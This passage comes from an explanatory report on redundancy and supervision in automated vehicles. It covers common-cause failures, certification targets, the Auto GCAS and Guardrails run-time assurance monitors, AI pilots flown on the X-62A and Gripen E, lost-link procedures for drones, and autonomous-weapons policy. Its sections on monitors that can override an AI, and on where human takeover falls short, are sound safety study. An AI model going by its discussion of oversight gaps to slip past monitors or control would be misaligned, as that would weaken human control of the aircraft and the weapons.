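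Records from nuclear plants suggest that 1 per cent is not pessimistic. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh and colleagues, 1988) gives typical values of β from reactor experience, ranging from a few per cent for some pumps to nearly 20 per cent for the breakers that shut a reactor down, with an average of about 10 per cent. These figures do not transfer directly to flight computers, because they mostly cover mechanical and electrical parts and many of the shared failures came from maintenance. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, includes a scoring method that produces values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the electronics that make decisions, and up to 10 per cent for sensors and actuators.

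The F-111's record is also loosely consistent with a small shared component. If its channels had failed independently at the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the aircraft would have had about 0.01 double failures on average in 350,000 hours, but it had one. A single event is weak evidence, and the channels' true failure rate may have been higher.

Sensors are particularly exposed to shared causes of failure because they have to touch the outside air. *Evaluation of Sensor Failure Detection, Identification and Accommodation (SFDIA) Performance* (2014) notes that duplicated airspeed probes all meet the same weather, so conditions that cause one to fail may cause the rest to fail too. This happened in the accidents with false air data. EASA has since set up research into air-data sensors that fail together and agree with one another, because voting between them cannot detect the fault.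 The project's engineers are studying methods such as estimating airspeed from other flight measurements that ice on a probe does not affect.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Identical computers running the same program share every mistake in it. Such a mistake destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, a case included in the review *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013). The rocket had two identical navigation units. According to the official inquiry, both tried to convert a number too large for the space allotted to it, and both shut down. The backup failed 0.072 seconds before the unit it was supposed to replace. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence.

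One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification and use the output that most of the programs agree on. If the teams make different mistakes, this majority vote will remove most of them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports a test of whether the mistakes are independent.

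Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, working separately. The program was for a simplified missile-defence system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

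Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number.

Voting still reduced failures. A typical program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. A trio failed when at least two of its members were wrong, and the average across every possible trio of the 27 programs was about 37 failures, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on only about one input in a million, so a designer who multiplied the probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

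A model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 explains how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. One program fails with an average probability of E[θ], but two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, suppose programs never fail on 99 per cent of inputs and fail one time in ten on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

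Supporters of N-version programming objected that the experiment used inexperienced students and small programs, that its acceptance test was too easy, and that a proper development process would have removed many of the shared faults. At UCLA, Avižienis, Lyu and Schütz had six teams write automatic-landing programs, each in a different language. *In Search of Effective Diversity* (1988) reported that the programs shared few faults. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that failures are independent, and had not claimed that N-version programming was useless.

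The factor of 19 applies only to one set of student programs, as the critics said, and a better process might well produce fewer shared faults. But anyone who wants to multiply the failure probabilities must show that the programs fail independently, and a handful of programs with few known shared faults cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Leveson later raised the same difficulty about nuclear plants. Their very low calculated accident rates assumed that the safety barriers worked on different physical principles, and replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption.

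The model also suggests how to choose a backup. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to two programs produced by different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the two methods tend to fail on different inputs, the covariance is small and can even be negative. A second team writing the same kind of program may make errors on the same inputs as the first. The X-29's analogue circuits had a simpler control law and no number formats to overflow, so they were less likely to fail on the same inputs as the digital program. Both designs could still be based on the same mistaken assumption about how the aircraft behaves.

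Airbus and Boeing vary their redundant computers in different ways. On the Airbus A320, the ELACs and SECs have different processors and different programs. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three lanes built around different processors. The lanes run one program translated by three different compilers, which protects against faults in the processors and compilers but not against a mistake in the program itself. The landing at Tallinn showed a limit of the Airbus approach. The two SECs that can control the elevators had the same design, and both stopped controlling them after the same bounce.

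### What the civil rules require

Hoh and Mitchell (1982) found in the first volume of *Flying Qualities of Relaxed Static Stability Aircraft* that the American rules on how an aircraft must handle had developed around aircraft without artificial stability. They thought most of the rules could stay, as long as regulators explained how to apply them to aircraft that depend on computers.

14 CFR 25.672, part of the American standards for airliners, is the rule that deals most directly with lost stability. It applies when an aircraft needs stability augmentation to meet the handling requirements. The pilot must receive a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if it went unnoticed. The pilot must also be able to counter such a failure at first without exceptional skill or strength, by switching off the faulty part or moving the controls in the normal way. After any single failure of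 the augmentation, the aircraft must remain safely controllable at the worst speed and height for that failure and be able to continue to a safe landing.

Because the rule refers to "any single failure", it does not require that a pilot be able to fly the aircraft with all its augmentation gone. An unstable airliner could in principle comply if no single failure removed its artificial stability.

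The total loss of stability comes under 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers aircraft systems in general. Under the current text, in effect since September 2024, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A designer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous single failure by calculating that it is rare. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the designer must also show that adding further protection is impractical, and keep the combined probability of the hidden failures to no more than 1 in 1,000.

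"Extremely improbable" is usually taken to mean an average of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion. This number comes from the regulator's guidance, not the rule itself. Regulators derived it from the accident rate. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of that, which is 10⁻⁹.

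Three channels with a 1 per cent common-cause share miss this target by a factor of 1,000. To meet it with the same channels, the designer would have to cut the share to 0.001 per cent or add a backup that the common cause does not affect.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that this also rules out measuring software reliability directly. Certification authorities ask developers to follow a stricter process when a software error could be catastrophic, rather than asking for a failure probability for the software. They also ask developers to look separately for shared causes of failure, such as a fire that reaches two computers in the same bay. Engineers therefore use component failure rates to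 calculate whether the hardware meets the 10⁻⁹ figure, but rely on a judgement about how carefully the software was developed.

### Military targets

The US military specification for flight controls, MIL-F-9490D (1975), limited how often flight-control failures could cause the loss of an aircraft, unless a contract set a different limit. The limit was 10⁻⁵ per flight for fighters (one loss in 100,000 flights) and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for large transports and bombers (one in two million).

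The 10,000-fold gap between the civil and fighter limits overstates how much safer civil aircraft have to be. The civil limit applies to each failure condition per hour, while the military limit covers all flight-control failures over a whole flight. If each of the 100 assumed civil failure conditions just met its limit, the total would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a fighter on a flight of an hour and a half, the military limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 70 times higher. For a large military aircraft on a five-hour flight, it is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as the civil total. The difference in these specifications is therefore mainly between fighters and large aircraft, whether military or civil.

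The fighter limit was lenient compared with recent experience, since the US Air Force's rate of about one ejection per 110,000 flight hours includes all causes, not just flight-control failures.

### Electric air taxis

Electric vertical take-off aircraft depend on computers as fighters do, but like airliners they cannot eject their occupants. In a hover, air does not flow over a wing or tail fast enough to steady the aircraft. Computers keep it level by changing the thrust of several rotors many times a second, which a person could not do by hand. Designs with wings depend less on this in forward flight, but they still have to slow down to land. A parachute for the whole aircraft is little help close to the ground.

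Multiple rotors provide redundancy against a motor failure, but a single fault can still disable several rotors. In February 2022, an uncrewed prototype of Joby Aviation's air taxi crashed during a high-speed test after one propeller lost a blade and the damage spread to others. Rotors that share a battery or a control computer can also fail together, though that link is less visible.

EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, issued new rules for these aircraft in 2019, called a special condition, and revised them in 2024. The rules cover designs with up to nine passengers and divide them into two categories. Aircraft in the Enhanced category, which includes any that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas, must be able to continue to a safe landing after a failure. The Basic category allows a controlled emergency landing instead.

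EASA's guidance sets a maximum probability for each catastrophic failure condition. The last column shows what the limit would mean for one such condition in an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year.

| Category | Limit per flight hour | Expected interval between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced, any number of passengers | 10⁻⁹ | 500 years |
| Basic, seven to nine passengers | 10⁻⁹ | 500 years |
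| Basic, two to six passengers | 10⁻⁸ | 50 years |
| Basic, up to one passenger | 10⁻⁷ | 5 years |

Three channels with a 1 per cent common-cause share give a result of 10⁻⁶, and at that level the fleet would have two accidents a year. It would have 80 a year if its flights lasted 15 minutes each and it met only the old military limit for fighters.

A small air taxi in the Enhanced category must therefore meet the airliner figure, even if it carries only one or two people. Some manufacturers have argued that this is too strict for a small aircraft. EASA's choice is easier to defend for a service that sells tickets to the public and flies over cities, where people on the ground share the risk without having agreed to it.

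The United States took a different legal route. In 2022, the FAA decided to treat these aircraft as "powered-lift", a special class, and to draw up criteria for each design from existing rules. It published final criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer's Midnight in May. The criteria require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, as the rules for airliners do. General guidance for the class followed in 2025. Separate criteria can suit an unusual design better than one rulebook, but they make manufacturers' safety cases harder to compare.

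Progress has been slower than the companies forecast. At the end of 2025, neither the FAA nor EASA had certified an electric air taxi. Joby had just begun powered ground tests of the first aircraft it had built for the FAA's own flight testing. In Germany, Lilium and Volocopter became insolvent in late 2024, although a new owner later bought Volocopter's business.

China's aviation regulator acted first, approving the design of a pilotless aircraft, the EH216-S, in October 2023 under special conditions written for it. In March 2025 it licensed two operators to carry paying passengers. The aircraft, made by EHang in Guangzhou, has 16 small rotors mounted in pairs on eight arms and carries two passengers, who have no flight controls. Staff on the ground monitor each flight and can intervene, for example by ordering the aircraft to land, but its own computers still have to keep it stable as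 it lands.

Nobody on board the EH216-S is expected to take over, so it avoids the problem of a surprised pilot. But it also has no pilot to help when a fault leaves the aircraft controllable, for example by choosing a field to land in or noticing that a reading makes no sense. EHang had reported more than 40,000 safe trial flights of its EH216 family by the time the design was approved. If none of them ended in a serious accident, the record would support a serious accident rate below about one in 13,000 flights. Any claim of a lower rate has to rest on the aircraft's design and on how thoroughly the regulator examined it.

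## Flight tests in which software supervises a pilot or an AI

Redundant computers keep an aircraft stable, but they don't stop a pilot from flying it into a mountain. Since 2014, many American fighters have carried software that takes control from the pilot when a crash is seconds away and returns it once the aircraft is safe. Engineers want to use similar software to supervise AI pilots, because they cannot test every situation in which an AI might make a dangerous choice.

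### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a primary controller, which may be a person or an AI, and a backup controller that performs a simple, thoroughly tested manoeuvre. A monitor keeps predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and switches to the backup just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to work.

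The monitor has to look ahead because a crash can become inevitable before the machine breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. If a is the strongest braking available and d is the distance to the wall, the car can stop only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad

With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 50 metres to spare, the highest safe speed is about 100 kilometres an hour.

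The conditions from which the backup manoeuvre works form a safe set. This set lies inside the recoverable set and is usually smaller, because a different manoeuvre might save the aircraft when the tested one would not. Designers accept the smaller set because they can check one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than every possible one.

A monitor can predict only a limited time ahead, so the backup manoeuvre has to end in a condition that the machine can hold indefinitely. A car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a constant height. Predicting further ahead lets the monitor recognise more conditions as safe, but makes the prediction less accurate.

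Run-time assurance is attractive for an AI pilot because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, and can retrain the AI without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace that confidence. Its guarantees also depend on how well the engineers' model matches the real aircraft.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

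In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. As the third call came, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

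Auto GCAS compares the predicted path of a recovery with a digital map of the terrain. It intervenes when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground. On the F-16 the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull.

A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose the aircraft dives at an angle γ and a constant speed V, takes a time t to roll level, and then pulls n times the force of gravity. The height it loses is

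h = Vt sin γ + (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second is the height lost during the pull. At 400 knots, with a 5 g pull and an illustrative 1.5 seconds for the roll, the aircraft needs about 300 metres to recover from a 30-degree dive and 780 metres from a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum height would therefore trigger the recovery too early in shallow dives or too late in steep ones.

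Hobbs and colleagues list the system's three requirements in an order that seems backwards for a safety device: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Under the first requirement, the recovery must not put the aircraft in an uncontrollable state, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The recovery must also not start during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its angle of attack is excessive, or when a subsystem the software relies on has failed. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, for example, the software could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

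The "do not interfere" requirement means that the recovery must not start during landings, and that pilots can turn the system off or reduce its safety buffers for low flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection. That risk is the practical reason non-interference ranks above preventing collisions.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would annoy them. The engineers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. They counted any intervention later than that limit as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 60-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 270 metres of height.

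The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business repeated those numbers in late 2026 as "at least" 12 and 13, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The F-16 figures do not cover every aircraft, since Lockheed Martin has also credited the system with saving an F-22 pilot in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

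These counts are good evidence that the system works in service, though counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. They do not measure how often the system failed to prevent a crash or intervened needlessly. The repeated figure is probably out of date, because Lockheed Martin's page gives the same count in text that refers to 2020 as a future date.

The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Taiwanese lawmakers had pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash. If so, Auto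 GCAS might not have helped, because it relies on the aircraft's own computers to fly the recovery.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot's commands to the backup manoeuvre. That suits a rare emergency but would disrupt a pilot or AI that often works near a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Guardrails, software that gradually mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's. The flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024 in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

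Let x stand for the aircraft's condition, including its position, height and attitude, and let h(x) be a number that is positive inside all the limits and negative outside them. If the backup manoeuvre began now, the aircraft would be in some condition x_b(t) after t seconds. Guardrails looks ahead for a time T and calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_b(T)), min h(x_b(t)) for t from 0 to T }

The function h_b is at least zero once the aircraft has reached a condition it can safely hold. The implicit safe set contains every condition for which h_I is at least zero. An aircraft is in this set if it could start the backup manoeuvre now, stay inside the limits throughout and end in a condition it can safely hold. Engineers call the set implicit because the software tests only the aircraft's current condition and never calculates the set's boundary in advance.

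Guardrails then combines the two sets of commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

Here λ is the blending factor, not the divergence rate it stood for earlier. At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the backup does. The constant β sets how quickly control shifts as the margin shrinks. For instance, if β is set so that the pilot keeps half the control with 200 feet of margin, the pilot has about 94 per cent with 800 feet and none at the boundary.

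The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height. A steady turn at a bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees, and has a radius of

R = V²/(g tan φ)

At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft's turn radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If it were flying straight at a forbidden area, it would have to be turning about 12 seconds before reaching the edge, and start rolling slightly before that.

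The researchers ran fourteen scenarios over five flights, with the pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. They limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g and the altitude to between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and they set a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Some scenarios tested a single limit and others a combination.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
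|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limit; measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Climbed at the ceiling, then dived at the floor | Aircraft stayed within the limits but oscillated mildly near them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it | Aircraft turned and flew alongside it |
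| All three | Repeated attempts, one test lasting ten minutes | Geofence and altitude floor held; small load overshoots |

In one combined test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees and held it parallel to the geofence for about half a minute while the pilot tried to roll across it. When the pilot turned away, the software returned control. The pilot then banked hard the other way and headed for the geofence again with the nose down. Guardrails kept the aircraft out of the forbidden area and let the pilot pull up from the altitude floor at no more than 4 g.

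Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, but that claim needs qualifying because the measured load at times briefly exceeded the limit. Guardrails restricted the load it commanded, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow the command with a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. The designers could fix this with a wider margin or a more detailed model.

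The oscillations are harder to remove. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft away. As the margin grew, λ fell and the pilot's commands had more effect again, so the aircraft bounced gently up and down. A stronger blend would reduce the bouncing by taking more control from the pilot. The researchers chose not to use one because they wanted the pilot to keep some control throughout. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1.

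The simplified model also left out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggested adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The software can enforce only the limits its designers give it, so it could keep an aircraft inside its geofence and still let it stall.

All the flights had a human pilot. The paper's introduction mentions supervising both human pilots and AI-based controllers, but these tests did not show Guardrails restraining an AI. The guarantee does not depend, in theory, on where the commands come from, but an AI might change its commands faster than a person or push against a limit for longer, which could make the oscillations worse. The lead author runs 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so an independent test would be valuable.

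The Air Force has since tested related software on the same aircraft. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that engineers tested improved safety rules in April 2026, meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by users. Kohler gives no results and describes this test separately from one in which an AI used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target.

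### AI pilots on the X-62A and the Gripen E

AI agents first flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). Some of the agents came from an Air Force Research Laboratory project and fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The others belonged to Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that software from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had flown. The programme had planned to begin with smaller aircraft but skipped that step because the X-62A was available.

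The Air Combat Evolution program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School called them the first use of machine learning agents "to control the flight path of fighter aircraft" (DefenseScoop, 2024).

By September 2023, the AI was flying against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. A Test Pilot School officer quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

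Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, and Edwards Air Force Base reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. Even if that was true of all 21 flights, the rate at which pilots would need to intervene could still be as high as one flight in seven. The safety pilot's switch also offered little protection in the last second of a nose-to-nose pass. The team therefore had to build up gradually, learning what the AI would do before trying manoeuvres that left a person no time to correct it.

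Saab tested a different AI in a Gripen E, a later version of the Swedish fighter. Saab (2025) announced three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, starting on 28 May. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which flew complex manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a pilot on board and used target data from the Gripen E's own sensors, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Airframer reported that the team varied the speeds, angles and starting positions during that flight.

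Accounts differ on whether the AI or the pilot gave the command to fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that Centaur "issued fire commands", whereas Saab says it cued the pilot to fire. The War Zone's account agrees with Saab's and adds that the weapons were simulated. Saab's version, in which the pilot decides whether to fire, is more likely to be accurate because the company ran the flights. The safety pilot could also take back control of the aircraft.

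In more recent work, the AI has more urgent decisions to make. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that Air Force test pilots used an AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile.

### Taking over from the AI and from the computers beneath it

In these tests, the AI chose where the aircraft should go and how hard it should manoeuvre, while other computers kept the aircraft stable. On the X-62A, a module called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation receives the AI's commands. Singletary and colleagues describe how it converts a commanded load factor into a pitch rate and passes that rate to lower layers of software, which calculate how far to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder.

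The Gripen E has a similar division. Saab keeps flight-critical software separate from tactical software, so engineers can change the tactical software without recertifying the flight controls. The flight control computers keep the aircraft stable whether the pilot or Centaur is choosing the manoeuvres.

A safety pilot who disengages the AI takes over choosing manoeuvres, but the pilot's stick inputs still pass through the computers that stabilise the aircraft. If those computers all failed, disengaging the AI would not help, and the pilot would have to eject.

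| What fails | What can replace it | What the safety pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI choosing the manoeuvres | The pilot | Disengage the AI and fly through the flight control computers |
| Monitor that enforces limits | The pilot, without its protection | Switch it off |
| One stabilising computer | The remaining computers | Usually nothing urgent |
| All the stabilising computers | Nothing | Eject |

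The claim that a human could take over at any time is therefore true of the AI tests only in a limited sense. The flights show that people can supervise an AI that works through proven flight controls, but they provide no evidence about an AI that stabilises the aircraft itself. That design would give the least predictable software the one job that no person could take over.

The division also makes the tests safer than they may sound. If the AI stops sending commands, the aircraft remains stable, and the pilot has about as long to respond as in ordinary flight. The danger comes from unsafe AI commands that the flight controls carry out, such as a turn towards another aircraft. Auto GCAS or a monitor like Guardrails can catch some of these, but only if its designers anticipated the hazard.

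### Uncrewed combat aircraft and lost links

An uncrewed aircraft has the stabilising computers and the AI but no safety pilot on board. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, flew in 2025 and were awaiting a possible production order in February 2026, according to AIAA. That month the programme began testing weapons integration, the Air Force Safety Center announced.

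The operator of such an aircraft chooses and cancels tasks, and nobody on the ground steers it with a stick in normal operation. When Anduril's prototype first flew, the company said that the aircraft managed its own controls and throttle, followed a mission plan and returned to land at the push of a button.

Distance limits what the operator can correct. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit travels at least 72,000 kilometres between the aircraft and the ground, so sending a picture down and a command back takes about 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. An attentive person needs another 0.2 seconds to react, which brings the delay to 0.68 seconds. By the delay limit derived earlier, the operator could at best stabilise an aircraft that took more than 0.47 seconds to double a deviation. All four unstable aircraft in AGARD's list diverged faster than that. Encoding the video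 and processing the commands would add further delay.

Supervising the AI is easier, but delays still limit it. If two aircraft approach each other at 1,200 miles an hour and an operator takes two seconds to react to an alarm, the gap between them shrinks by about 1,300 metres before the operator's command arrives by satellite. That is more than twice the distance at which the X-62A passed the F-16. A radio link to a nearby fighter would remove most of the signal delay, but the two seconds of human reaction would remain, and the pilot of that fighter would have to fly it while supervising the AI.

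The link can also fail altogether, so designers have to choose in advance whether the aircraft will then continue its mission, circle and wait, return to base, or crash in a chosen area. Returning to base is the natural choice in peacetime, but in war an enemy could send aircraft home by jamming their radios. An aircraft that continued its mission would do so with no one able to stop it. Uncrewed aircraft have a last resort that crewed aircraft lack, because deliberately crashing one in an empty place destroys only the aircraft.

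These procedures have failed in older, simpler drones. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its control link in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base automatically, and it flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009, operators lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan. It was on course to leave the country, and the Air Force sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down.

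A Predator B crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows how a remote takeover can cause an accident. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the neighbouring console. A camera operator had been using a lever there to adjust the lens, but the same lever controlled the engine's fuel once the console was flying the aircraft. It was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped. The pilot had not followed the checklist for matching the levers. He did not realise what had happened, and shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure. The procedure required a climb, which was impossible with the engine stopped.

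The aircraft in all three cases had far less autonomy than the new prototypes, so the cases cannot be used to estimate the prototypes' accident rate. But they show that a lost-link procedure needs the same protection against shared faults as the flight controls. At Nogales, the emergency that made the procedure necessary had also disabled the engine that the procedure relied on.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

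The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to be able to fly the aircraft or to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and how people use it.

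The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, but some defensive systems are among the exceptions. Developers must test that a weapon behaves as expected in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

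Under the 2012 text, an uncrewed aircraft carrying weapons meant to attack only targets selected by an operator could not begin selecting its own targets when communications failed. This rule works even when nobody can reach the aircraft, because the operator has made the decision beforehand.

Critics of autonomous weapons object that a judgement made in advance can be out of date by the time a weapon is used, because civilians may have moved into the area or the target may have surrendered. Supporters reply that commanders already rely on such judgements when they fire a long-range missile. The comparison is weaker for an aircraft that can search for hours, because more can change in that time. If an aircraft needs two minutes to reach a target, its operator has up to two minutes to call off the attack, as long as the link works. If the link fails after the first minute, the only protection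 left is whatever limits on time, place and targets people set before takeoff.

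## Cars and reactors that bring themselves to a stop

An aircraft that loses contact with its operator still needs something to fly it, but a car can usually stop. Some cars brake to a halt if the driver ignores a request to take over, and driverless taxis can pull over by themselves. For decades, nuclear reactors have been able to shut themselves down. None of these designs depends on a quick human response, but parts of the machine have to keep working until it is safe, and sometimes long afterwards.

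### Who has to be ready to respond

A Level 3 car relies on its driver to take over when asked. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) explain in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that drivers can ignore this request at Level 4, so the car must be able to end the journey safely by itself.

A Level 3 car usually has to be able to stop by itself too, in case its driver fails to respond. That should be rare, whereas a Level 4 car with no driver has to stop itself whenever it meets something it can't handle.

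### The handover in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour. They can operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the problem is known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before getting there. For roadworks, bad weather or a fallen load, it issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and if its own equipment fails, it does so immediately.

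| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off entertainment on its screens and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or other signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds or later | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, with hazard lights on |
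| Until it stops | Brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| At rest | Switches the automation off and stays put until someone drives it away |

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the car's own action to reach a lower-risk condition, usually a stop. If v is the car's speed and a its braking, the shortest time and distance from the request to a standstill are

t = 10 + v/a and d = 10v + v²/2a

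With steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Speed (km/h) | Time to stop (s) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 | 201 |
| 95 | 17 | 351 |
| 130 | 19 | 524 |

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, though some drivers took nearly twice as long. The manoeuvre is needed for those drivers and for anyone who has fallen asleep.

The car may take a while to detect that a driver is asleep. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing the transition demand. A driver who faints just after giving those signs could therefore travel for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car begins to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the automation is still driving normally.

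The rules also deal with the problem that began the accident at Tallinn, where the A320's computers did not detect that a pilot had taken over. During a transition demand, the car gives up control only if the driver is holding the wheel and is either overriding the system or looking at the road or mirrors. The car can't then switch to a lesser form of automatic steering, because the driver might think it was still driving itself.

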